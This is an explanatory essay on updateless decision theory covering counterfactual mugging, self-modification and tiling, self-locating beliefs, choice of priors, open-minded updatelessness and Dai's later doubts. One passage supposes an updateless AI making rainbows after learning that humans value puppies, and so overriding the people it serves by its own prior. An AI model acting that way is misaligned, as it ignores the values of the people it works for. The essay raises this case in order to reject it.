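Suppose Omega forecasts the agent's choice on Sunday, and the agent commits itself on Monday without having heard of the game. On Tuesday Omega tells the agent that the coin landed tails, explains when she made her forecast, and asks for the $100. The agent has to work out what it would have committed to on Monday if it had known everything except the result of the toss.

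For a causal agent, nothing it did on Monday could have changed Sunday's forecast. Let q be its probability that Omega forecast payment. The possible commitments are worth

- paying: 0.5 × q × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100
- refusing: 0.5 × q × $10,000

Refusing is better by $50 whatever q is, so Son of CDT refuses. An evidential agent treats a commitment to pay as evidence that Omega predicted it. If Omega is right 99% of the time, committing to pay is worth $4,900 and committing to refuse is worth $50, so Son of EDT pays.

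Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same exception in Newcomb's problem. The new agent takes one box if Omega examines it, but takes both if she examined the original causal agent and worked out what its successor would do. Any further agents that the successor creates will make an exception for the same moment. The exception depends on whether the commitment caused the forecast, not just on which came first. If Omega makes her forecast on Wednesday from a copy of the agent's code that she took on Sunday, Son of CDT still refuses to pay. Likewise, the causal program in the story of the virus saw no point in rewriting itself because the researcher already had its original code.

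So Son of CDT can still suffer some of the losses the commitment was supposed to prevent. Omega can foresee the exception from her Sunday copy, so she will usually forecast refusal, and the agent can expect only about $50 from the game. A causal theorist will reply, as with the closed box, that the agent did as well as it could given a forecast it could not affect. Committing to a policy therefore doesn't avoid the dispute between causal and evidential theorists, because they disagree about which policy to commit to.

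It may even be unclear what a causal theorist means by the best policy in advance. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor who bases her forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. At any time after birth, a causal agent would commit to taking both boxes. But if we imagine the agent choosing its own genes before birth, it would choose genes for taking one box. The updateless causal agent that MacDermott and colleagues define doesn't have this problem, because it treats its policy as a cause of the forecast no matter when the forecast was made.

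Few people need to worry about such early forecasts, because nobody has studied most people closely enough to predict what they would commit to. A more practical danger, discussed in *Open-minded updatelessness*, is that people commit themselves before thinking of a relevant possibility.

### Agents that keep their own rule

A causal agent that expects to meet Omega has a reason to replace its own decision rule. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask which rules an agent would choose to keep. They are interested in whether an AI system's safety properties would survive if it could rewrite its own code. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. A decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent, and they give CDT in Newcomb's problem as an example.

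In their model, self-modification is a kind of act. Some of the acts in a policy π force the agent to respond in a particular way to other observations. Each such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to alter its circuits with a soldering iron. Replacing every self-modifying act with its counterpart and writing the forced responses directly into the policy gives a new policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour as π without self-modification.

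The first theorem is about UDT1.1, Dai's corrected rule, which selects a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, in the sense that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy π,

E[u | π] = E[u | eff(π)]

so modifying itself never gets the agent anything that it could not get without doing so. For instance, a program that expects to meet Omega could rewrite itself to pay on tails, or it could just pay on tails. Both policies are worth $4,950 if rewriting is free. An updateful program has a reason to rewrite itself only because it knows that otherwise it won't pay.

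Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust its later self. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking in each situation and can't predict exactly what it will decide. They therefore turn to Dai's 2009 rule, now called UDT1.0, which chooses one act at a time.

An agent that follows UDT1.0 can coordinate badly with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory, and then presses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let r be the probability it assigns to its other choice being red. Pressing red is worth $5 × r and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − r), so it presses red if r is above two thirds. An agent in this position would gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

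The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in it also looks at least as good when the agent considers that act alone. Under this assumption, UDT1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues point out that this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

In the third theorem, the agent knows that it will follow UDT1.0 but not which act it will choose. Each self-modification can change only one other response, and the theorem still needs assumptions about fairness and coordination. The most demanding assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best choice available. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe all their results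 as mathematical sketches.

The first theorem holds for any prior, even a foolish one, so an agent's willingness to keep its rule is weak evidence that the rule serves it well. The theorems also don't give an agent that already faces the problem when it comes into existence a reason to become updateless. An updateful agent that has seen tails would also keep its rule at that point, because changing it would cost $100.

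### Caring about worlds that did not happen

An agent that has seen tails might still care what would have happened on heads. Suppose that it values a dollar in the heads world as much as w dollars in its own. If the predictor is perfect, paying is worthwhile when

w × $10,000 > $100

or when w is above 1%. If the prize were only $101, w would have to be above 99%. An updateless agent facing a fair coin acts as though w were 1, so one can describe being updateless as having preferences about counterfactual worlds.

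This motive also applies to an agent born into the problem, since caring about another world does not require an earlier commitment. Some agents may care because they think the other world exists. They must then find its existence likely enough, and Nesov made the coin deterministic so that they would not. Others may care about the other world even if it does not exist.

The agent also has to be evidential or timeless. An evidential agent treats its own payment as evidence that, on heads, Omega would have predicted payment, and so as good news about the heads world. An ordinary causal agent refuses to pay, however much it cares about the heads world, because paying has no causal effect on that world.

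These preferences explain why the agent pays, but paying for this reason doesn't support the argument from exploitability. The agent is spending $100 on something it wants, and an agent without the same preferences makes no mistake by keeping its money. An agent that wants only money for itself in the actual world still has no reason to pay.

Preferences of this kind are also harder to defend when the game depends on a mathematical fact. Omega might say that she would have paid out if the trillionth digit of pi had been even, but the digit is odd. There is no possible world in which that digit is even, and *Disentangling four motivations* calls it nonsensical to care about an impossible world. An agent could care about a possible world in which Omega bet on the digit being odd, but that changes the offer.

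### Suspecting that one is the simulation

Self-locating beliefs are an agent's beliefs about who it is or what time it is. An agent can be uncertain about these things even if it knows which possible world is actual, and *Against Self-Location* (2024) calls such uncertainty purely self-locating.

Suppose that Omega makes her forecast by simulating the agent if the coin lands heads, and that the simulated agent is also told the coin landed tails. Exactly one agent then hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands, so an agent who hears it can reasonably assign a probability of one half to being the simulation. Paying causes the real agent to gain $10,000 if the payer is the simulation and to lose $100 if it is not. The expected value of paying is therefore $4,950, the same as before the toss, but a causal agent reaches this figure without using its earlier probabilities. The reasoning needs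 no commitment, so it works even for an agent that comes into existence already facing the problem, provided that the simulated agent cares about the real one. The simulation also changes the problem, because Omega now lies to the simulated agent about the coin.

Omega might also forecast in a way that defeats the reasoning. If the agent is very complex, she might simulate only a rough version, which could behave differently. If the agent wants to make paperclips, she might simulate one that follows the same procedure but wants to make staplers. She would still learn how the procedure responds, but the simulated agent would not care about making paperclips. This is mainly a problem for causal agents, since an evidential agent can still treat its own choice as evidence about the simulated agent's choice.

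### How far the simulation argument extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal agent could reason as if it might be in a simulation even when the predictor does not run one. If the agent assigns a probability of one half to being in the simulation and one half to being outside it, taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem has an expected payoff $499,500 higher than taking both. But the right probabilities are harder to find when the predictor is less reliable.

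Suppose that the predictor is right 75% of the time. One can model her as tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads, and simulating the agent on tails. The agent makes one choice on heads and two on tails. Philosophers disagree about what it should believe in such a case:

- Halfers keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it between the two choices, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation.
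- Thirders give equal probability to all three positions, so it has a 1/3 chance.

With $1,000,000 at stake, either probability supports taking one box. But suppose the closed box contains either $2,500 or nothing. In advance, one-boxing is worth $1,875 and two-boxing is worth $1,625. A causal thirder calculates that one-boxing is better by 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167. A causal halfer calculates the advantage of one-boxing as 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000, or −$125, and takes both boxes. So the causal agent has to be a thirder to follow the best policy.

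In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that a causal agent with thirder beliefs can always accept the policy that is best in advance, as long as everything that depends on its policy is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

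F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave the same way if she simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Three simulations on each of two occasions make six, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the simulations and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

No finite number of simulations can reproduce some other kinds of dependence, such as one that involves a square root. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a rule that does without simulations. The agent gives more weight to being in a given position if behaviour there responds more strongly to small changes in its own policy. They prove that a causal agent with these beliefs can accept a policy π if and only if, for every action a,

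∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0

Shifting a little probability towards any action must not, to a first approximation, raise the policy's expected utility as calculated in advance. The best policy always meets this condition.

Other policies can pass the test too, because it requires only that a causal agent that expects to follow a policy would be content with that policy. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which gives her an expected utility of about 2.19. But she can also accept always defecting, which gives her 2.08, or cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, her worst policy, which gives her 1.68. Similarly, in the Bomb case, an agent that expected to take Right had no reason to switch to Left.

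The result also assumes that the agent can randomise its choice, that its random choices at different times are independent, and that other parts of the world respond smoothly to changes in its policy. A predictor who rewards only agents that are certain to take one box violates the last assumption. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without that assumption, no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs will always let a causal agent accept the best policy. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, recognises that its choice affects what that copy does, and gives no probability to being in positions that never arise.

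A causal theorist might also doubt that these are really beliefs about where one is. Cooper and colleagues let the agent give some probability to being something with different observations. Otherwise, twins in different-coloured shoes could each rule out being the other, and would defect if they were causal agents. So a twin who sees that her shoes are brown must allow that she might be the one in black shoes. This looks more like a way of representing dependence than an ordinary judgement about who one is. In its favour, the probabilities do not depend on the payoffs, so nobody can choose them to favour a particular act. But the theory was built to support policies that are best in advance, and someone who doubts that these policies matter after an observation can also doubt the beliefs.

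### Rejecting every rival

The fourth motive for adopting updatelessness is that the alternatives fail. Someone might reject CDT for taking both boxes and EDT for paying the honest researcher who wrote about the scandal, then turn to timeless decision theory or a general commitment. But neither makes an agent pay Omega if a game about a digit of pi was already under way when the agent came into existence. An updateless agent does pay in that case if its prior treats the digit as uncertain.

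But refusing to pay in that game counts as a failure only for someone who already thinks the agent should pay. *Disentangling four motivations* acknowledges that one can equally say that the other result was impossible, and that an agent wins by keeping its money. Anyone arguing by elimination also has to consider the remaining theory's problems. Under updateless decision theory, some agents should burn to death in Bomb, and the theory does not specify which prior agents should use.

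The post's stronger reason is that updateful theories have trouble with self-locating beliefs. Evidential agents that are thirders can be Dutch-booked, and so can causal agents that use the self-sampling assumption, on which one reasons as if one were a random member of some group of observers. Updateless agents avoid the difficulty by never asking which observer they are. A commenter doubts that anyone can avoid it, because an agent needs some view about how likely it was to exist in each possible world before it can treat its own existence as evidence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that evidential agents can keep updating on such evidence. If they can, the Dutch books do not give them a reason to become updateless.

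### Keeping faith with a past self

A more recent proposal defends updateless acts as kept commitments rather than as rational choices. Causal or evidential theory would determine which act is rational, and a separate theory would determine what an agent should commit to. Someone who had made the general commitment would pay the driver out of loyalty to the past self who made it, while agreeing with the critics that paying brings no further benefit. People do something similar when they decide at night to get up early and then get up without reconsidering.

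This makes the behaviour easier to understand, and a causal theorist could accept it without changing their view of rational choice. But if the commitment makes any other act impossible, it is like the drug that Parfit's victim took, and the agent has nothing left to decide. If the agent can still refuse, its loyalty has to be a motive strong enough to outweigh the loss. If keeping faith is worth $5,000 to the agent, it will pay Omega $100 and the driver $1,000, and an ordinary updateful theory will recommend both payments. But the agent will not burn to death in Bomb unless it cares more about loyalty than about its life.

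Some people may care that much, and a few might take Left rather than betray their earlier selves. Most would presumably have a limit, so they would behave like an updateless agent only when the stakes were low enough. An agent born into the problem has a different difficulty, since its past self never promised Omega anything. It would have to keep a promise it would have made if it had known about the game, and loyalty to one's past self does not obviously include keeping such hypothetical promises.

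## How far back the refusal to update should reach

Updateless decision theory leaves open which of an agent's earlier probabilities should count as its prior, since these keep changing as the agent makes observations. Thought experiments usually specify the prior, but an agent outside one has to choose its own, and if it chooses badly it can do worse than it would have by updating.

### Early priors and late ones

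An agent that uses a late prior, such as its beliefs from this morning, will be well informed, but it will behave updatefully about everything it learned before today. If Omega tossed her coin last year and the agent heard the result last week, it will refuse to pay. It would pay if it used a prior from before it heard the result, but an agent that relies on its earliest beliefs keeps acting on any mistakes in them.

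Demski's 2024 essay *in defense of open minded udt* argues that early priors are a serious problem because an agent needs a broad prior to learn. An agent that might be in any of many kinds of world has to start by giving some probability to each, including the strange ones. This is not a problem for an updateful agent, which drops a strange world as soon as it sees that it is somewhere else, but an updateless agent keeps that world in its calculation forever.

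Demski's example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy is to choose updatefully everywhere else, including on Earth. An updateless agent that began with an even chance of ending up in Lizard World may therefore refuse to pay Omega even when it can see that it is on Earth. The lizards are much like No-mega, and Demski thinks a broad prior will probably contain something like them.

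The agent doesn't have to take Lizard World very seriously. If the lizards pay $10 million and L is their prior probability, paying Omega is the better policy only when

(1 − L) × $4,950 > L × $10,000,000

so L must be below about one in 2,000.

The losses can also be much larger than a missed prize from Omega. Suppose an updateless agent's prior gives a 1% chance to a world whose inhabitants pay $10 million to anyone who would give away their savings on Earth. The expected reward is $100,000, so the agent will give away savings of up to about $101,000. Nobody on Earth has to exploit the agent or even know that it exists. A world that rewards the opposite behaviour could cancel the effect, but only if the agent gave it a similar weight. An updateful agent with the same prior sees that it is on Earth and keeps its money.

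### The mugger who comes back every week

Demski begins the essay with a case meant to trouble people who would pay Omega once. Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and the agent gives her $100. A week later she asks for another $100 and says she is still using the same toss. She will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, she would have simulated the tails world and paid the agent $10,000 each week that the simulated agent gave her $100. The agent can afford the payments, and its utility is still proportional to money.

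To keep the totals finite, suppose that the agent values a dollar next week at δ times a dollar today, where δ is slightly less than one. Under the prior, a policy of paying forever is worth

$4,950 + $4,950δ + $4,950δ² + … = $4,950 / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.999, this comes to $4.95 million. A policy of paying for 100 weeks and then stopping is worth about $471,000. Each further week of paying adds to the policy's value, so the best policy is never to stop. The agent learns nothing in week 100 that could change the calculation, since it has known from the beginning how the coin landed.

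Many people who would pay once are uneasy about paying repeatedly. By week 100 the agent has given Omega $10,000, and it has known for almost two years that it will never get anything back. Demski suspects that the heads world feels "very real" in the first few weeks, and that later the agent may feel foolish for spending so much on a world that never existed.

A defender of the standard rule can reply that this is one large mugging paid in instalments. At the same discount rate, the payments are worth $100,000 today, and the prize on heads would have been worth $10 million. Anyone who would pay $100,000 at once on those terms has no reason to refuse the instalments. This reply is correct, but it may only show that people agreed to the single payment because $100 is not much to lose. They may also have been thinking of a game with a new toss each time. In that game, an agent that pays for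 100 weeks can expect to be $495,000 richer, whereas with a single toss no later win can offset the losses.

The case is also uncomfortable because people normally revise a strategy that has lost money 100 times in a row. An updateless agent would bet correctly on the coin, but it would never reduce the weight it gives to heads when Omega visits. Demski thinks this conflicts with the theory's claim to solve decision problems, since a realistic agent must first learn which problem it is facing.

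### Updating after a delay

One remedy is for the agent to update eventually. Let P₀ be its first prior, and let Pₙ be the result of conditionalising P₀ on the first n observations. Under a condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent at time t follows the updateless rule with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. The agent can lag behind its evidence, but it must eventually use a prior that has been conditionalised on any given observation.

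For example, an agent might judge policies by the beliefs it held 52 weeks ago. If Omega keeps returning with the same coin toss, the agent pays for about a year and then stops, because its year-old beliefs now include the result. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because its year-old beliefs include her habits but not the latest toss. It also stops trying to please the lizards after its first year on Earth. This is close to the behaviour Demski wants.

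Demski also describes a stricter condition, learning-UDT, which requires the agent's choices to eventually be best according to P₀, P₁ and every later Pₙ. No agent can meet it in the weekly mugging, because paying is always best according to P₀ and refusing is best according to the later priors. An agent could meet it only if its first prior limited how much one possible world can depend on what the agent does in another. Demski leaves open whether any broad prior could do this and still make paying Omega the best choice when she uses new coins.

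The essay's main objection comes from an imaginary opponent, who argues that an agent that updates after a year is dynamically inconsistent and so has a reason to turn itself into an agent that never updates. With δ at 0.999, the agent values the payments after the first year at about $4.7 million under its first prior, and it would pay nearly that much for a contract forcing it to continue. The alternative is to choose a prior that excludes such cases, but an agent with that prior would be deluding itself, because nothing in reality rules out Omega or the lizards.

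Demski replies that the contract is worth $4.7 million only to an agent that trusts its first prior, and that a prior may supply bad reasons. He imagines people building an AI that will choose updatelessly on their behalf. They have narrowed their own prior to two candidates and cannot tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. If it gives both equal weight forever, the result will be catastrophic according to the correct one, so they should want the AI to update on which candidate is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position themselves, because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

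The opponent also argues that an agent must trust its own prior, since it expects those beliefs to guide it better than any others. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think Bob is better informed without knowing what he believes, and she can expect her later beliefs to be better than her present ones. In principle, her prior could contain a plan for every view she might later reach, but it would then have to contain detailed models of minds at least as large as her own.

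When Demski wrote this, he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep their own rule. The theorems that Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025 don't help with choosing a prior. A reader of the 2024 essay compared the difficulty to learning in a world with irreversible disasters. An agent in such a world must use its prior to decide which experiments are too dangerous to run, and it never learns what those experiments would have shown.

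### Betting on a digit of pi

Omega can play the game with a digit of pi instead of a coin. She asks the agent for a large random number n, without saying why, and then calculates the nth binary digit of pi. If the digit had been 1, she would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it was an agent that would give her $100 on learning that the digit was 0. The digit is 0, so she asks for the $100. An agent that pays shows logical updatelessness, which means refusing to change its policy when it learns a mathematical or logical fact.

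Before the agent learns the digit, the case for paying is the same as with a coin. The agent cannot calculate the digit, so it gives each answer a probability of one half. If Omega played many games with digits picked in this way, about half would presumably be 1, and agents that pay would end up much richer than those that refuse. It is also awkward to refuse for digits while paying for coins, because Nesov's coin is deterministic, and anyone who knew the physical laws and its exact starting position could calculate how it would land.

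The objection is again that no possible world contains the reward. The nth digit of pi had to be 0, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads if the toss had begun slightly differently. The agent assigned even odds only because it could not do the calculation.

The choice of a starting point is especially important for a logically updateless agent, because it determines how much mathematics the agent forgets. The first binary digit of pi after the point is 0. Hardly anyone would give Omega $100 because the digit might have been 1, but a child who had just heard of pi could have thought the two equally likely. An agent that forgets nothing refuses to pay whenever it already knows the digit, while one that goes back to its earliest beliefs pays even when the fact in question now seems as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

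Comparing policies also poses a practical difficulty, because an agent has to calculate their consequences and learns a logical fact from each calculation. If it fixes its beliefs before calculating anything, it may be unable to tell which policy is best, but if it calculates first, it may discover the digit. It can try to treat the results of calculations as observations and choose a policy for responding to them, but comparing those policies requires further calculation.

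The reader who raised the point about disasters would resolve this by making the agent updateless about physics but letting it update on logic as usual. This agent pays when the mugging depends on a coin flip and refuses when it depends on a digit of pi. It never spends money on impossible worlds, but it has to decide whether a "coin" whose result comes from a computer program counts as physical or logical. The proposal also doesn't solve the weekly mugging with a real coin, where the agent keeps paying indefinitely.

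### Thinking of a new possibility

So far the agent's prior has included every relevant possibility, though its weights may be foolish, but a prior can also leave something out. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin wrote *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) about agents that have never conceived of some possibility, like someone playing a board game without knowing one of its rules. Such an agent assigns the possibility no probability at all, not even zero.

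Their example is a game of Chicken in which two drivers, Alice and a predictor, head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The predictor moves first, having perfectly forecast how Alice will respond, and does whatever is best for itself given her policy. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare. An updateful Alice who sees the predictor dare will swerve to avoid the crash, so the predictor dares and she gets −1. An updateless Alice adopts the policy of daring whatever happens. The predictor foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0.

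Now suppose that some predictors are crazy and dare regardless of Alice's policy. If C is her prior probability that she faces a crazy one, the policies are worth

- always daring: −10 × C
- swerving when the predictor dares: −1

An updateless Alice should always dare if C is below one tenth, and otherwise swerve when the predictor dares.

But suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare whatever happens, confident that the predictor will swerve. When she sees it dare, she considers for the first time that it might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its original plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of the new possibility. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

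Conditionalising on evidence can never add a possibility to a prior, so thinking of a new one in this way is a different process. Open-minded Alice adds crazy predictors to her prior, but she still refuses to use the predictor's move as evidence about which kind she has met. If she decides that C should have been 1/2, she swerves. If she decides that it should have been 1/20, always daring was worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so she dares and crashes. An updateful Alice would swerve in either case, because she would take into account that the predictor has already dared.

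Open-mindedness creates an opportunity for a normal predictor that knows how Alice thinks. It can dare on purpose, so that the possibility of a crazy predictor occurs to her and she swerves. If she thinks C should have been above one tenth, the results are these:

| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded Alice | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded Alice | −1 | −1 |

Here Alice loses 1 if she is exploited, but 10 if she sticks to an incomplete prior and the predictor is crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They define a version of open-mindedness in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would leave the agent open to exploitation, but they prefer the exploitable version. Their preference is right by Alice's revised prior,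 because she would lose more from the protection than from the exploitation it prevents.

They do not say how to choose the revised prior. The principle of indifference would set C at 1/2. Alice might do better to consider how her opponents came to reason as they do, and how often that process would produce a crazy opponent. Another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, requires her to keep the ratios between the probabilities she already had. If she thought one possibility twice as likely as another, she should still think so after making room for a third. The philosophers Mahtani, Steele and Stefánsson have objected that becoming aware of a new possibility can itself be relevant to how likely the older ones are relative to each other.

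This flexibility is also a weakness. Alice has just seen a predictor dare, and she very much wants to conclude that C should have been large. Unless she has principles for setting priors that don't depend on what she has seen, her "revised prior" could in effect become a posterior. This kind of open-mindedness also doesn't change what happens in the weekly mugging. The agent always knew that the coin could land either way, so it has no new possibility to add and keeps paying.

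An open-minded agent may also sometimes prefer to close its mind, but Macé and colleagues suggest that it would need a special reason. For example, staying open-minded might take too much computation, later reflection might give the agent beliefs it now rejects, or other agents might respond better to a fixed policy. The last reason applies in Chicken, where a normal predictor swerves for a closed-minded Alice.

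### The cost of responding to what one learns

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that every version of updatelessness must trade off the value of information against strategic advantage. Information helps an agent choose an act that suits its situation, but if the act depends on something other agents can influence, they can use that to control what the agent does. In the game of Chicken, a driver who swerves exactly when the other drives straight will never crash, so anyone who knows this policy will drive straight. A driver who always drives straight cannot be made to swerve, but will crash into anyone with the same policy.

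Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it can learn whatever it likes and respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the agent still has to use some prior to decide which of its acts should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and may interfere with each other.

An agent that can foresee every use of a digit of pi faces no real trade-off. Its policy can be to pay Omega even after learning the digit, and to use the digit when a quiz host asks for it. Difficulty arises when the agent cannot list the uses in advance, or when they concern the same act. In Chicken, for example, Alice's response to a daring predictor cannot both protect her from crazy predictors and deter normal ones.

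If she learned everything first and decided afterwards what to ignore, her decision would depend on what she had learned. Finding out that the other driver was certain to dare would give her an excellent reason not to ignore that fact, and a driver who knew this would make sure she found out.

Two updateless drivers can do worse than two updateful ones. Suppose each may commit to daring before learning anything about the other, and an uncommitted driver will swerve for a committed one. With the payoffs above, committing is worth more than swerving if the chance that the other driver also commits is below 1/10. If each driver puts this chance at 1/20, committing is the best policy by each one's own prior, so both commit and crash.

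The danger also gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought much. A driver who keeps thinking may realise that the other has probably committed already, and will then want to swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that early advanced AI systems could rush into commitments for this reason while unaware of important possibilities, such as a bargaining partner with unfamiliar ideas about fairness. Soto was answering people who expected superintelligent AI systems to avoid such conflicts simply by being updateless. He thought it unlikely that these systems would all settle on the same degree of updatelessness, and saw open-mindedness as a way of choosing sensible partial commitments within the trade-off.

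Agents could therefore be updateless about some kinds of information and updateful about others. Soto hoped agents might find kinds of information that are usually safe to learn from, but doubted that any simple rule could identify them all.

### Bargaining between possible worlds

Demski's 2024 essay also suggests a way to decide how much an agent should sacrifice in one possible world for the sake of another. The agent imagines its hypotheses bargaining over a policy, rather than averaging their payoffs. In a standard solution due to John Nash, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement.

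*in defense of open minded udt* illustrates this with a mugger who approaches an agent five times over a single coin toss. The agent starts with $500 and would end up with nothing in both the heads world and the tails world if its versions in the two worlds failed to agree.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
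| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. An agent following the standard updateless rule pays all five times, because that rule considers only the total money across the two worlds, even if one of them is ruined.

This fits the intuition that it is sensible to pay once but not forever. But the result depends on what happens without an agreement. If the agents in both worlds would otherwise keep their $500, the agent in the tails world can only lose by paying, so it never agrees. Demski acknowledges this problem and imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain.

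In November 2025 he proposed a more definite rule, under which the hypotheses fall back on an updateful policy if they cannot agree. His example is an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows and will soon find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If people care only about their own world, the AI should learn their values and act on them, for an expected value of 95. But suppose they care equally about the world in which they would have had the other values. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 = 100, while acting on what the AI learns still has an expected value of 95. A standard updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

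The bargaining rule rejects this policy because the puppy hypothesis would lose everything under it. No other policy benefits both hypotheses, so the AI makes puppies for people who value them. The rule excludes policies that completely sacrifice one hypothesis, even if the prior would justify them, but still allows trades that benefit both.

For a single counterfactual mugging, the rule's answer depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains nothing under tails, and the agent refuses. If the whole game with its fair coin is one hypothesis, paying gains an expected $4,950 under it, and the agent pays. So the agent still has to decide which kinds of uncertainty to be updateless about, but now does so by choosing its hypotheses. Demski also points out that the rule breaks down if two hypotheses have exactly opposed interests. One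 can gain only if the other loses, so the product of their gains is never positive, and the rule cannot identify an improvement for all the other hypotheses.

### Dai's later doubts

Dai has become less confident in the theory he founded. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he is unsure whether it is on the right track. At first it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and nobody knew how long the remaining difficulties would stay open. He now thinks its supporters might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of new puzzles.

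One of these puzzles is how to make logical updatelessness work, given that agents can race to commit by thinking less as well as by acting sooner. Another is that the theory treats an agent's beliefs about which observer it is as preferences about different worlds, without explaining where those preferences should come from. The theory also assumes that an agent can inspect its own source code to find which other choices depend on its own. People can't do this, so it is unclear how they should apply the theory.

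Dai also describes a population in which updateless agents end up poorer than causal ones. Most of its members are timeless or updateless agents, who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because most of their opponents reason as they do. A few are causal agents, who defect, and nobody can tell which ones they are. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $2, mutual defection pays each $1, and when only one player defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If 1% of the population is causal, a cooperator averages $1.98 and a causal agent averages $2.98. The causal agents have no reason to become updateless, and Dai asks why the newer theory should count as an advance.

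One commenter replied that you always benefit from being mistaken for a member of a trusted group, just as you benefit from cheating when nobody suspects you. This explains how the causal agents profit, and the cooperators are still better off than if everyone defected. But the commenter concedes that causal agents are richer in this population, which is a problem for anyone who defends updatelessness by comparing how much agents win.

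Another commenter, who works on a mathematical theory of learning, summarised Dai's post as suggesting that updateless decision theory might have been a wrong turn. Dai thought this slightly too strong but basically accurate. The commenter believed that recent progress supported the intuition behind updatelessness, but not any of the early attempts to formalise it.

Dai and the commenter also disagreed about the prior. The commenter thought it was subjective, because each prior does well in the kinds of universe to which it gives high probability, and no prior does best in all of them. Dai had already said he would find such an answer unsatisfying.
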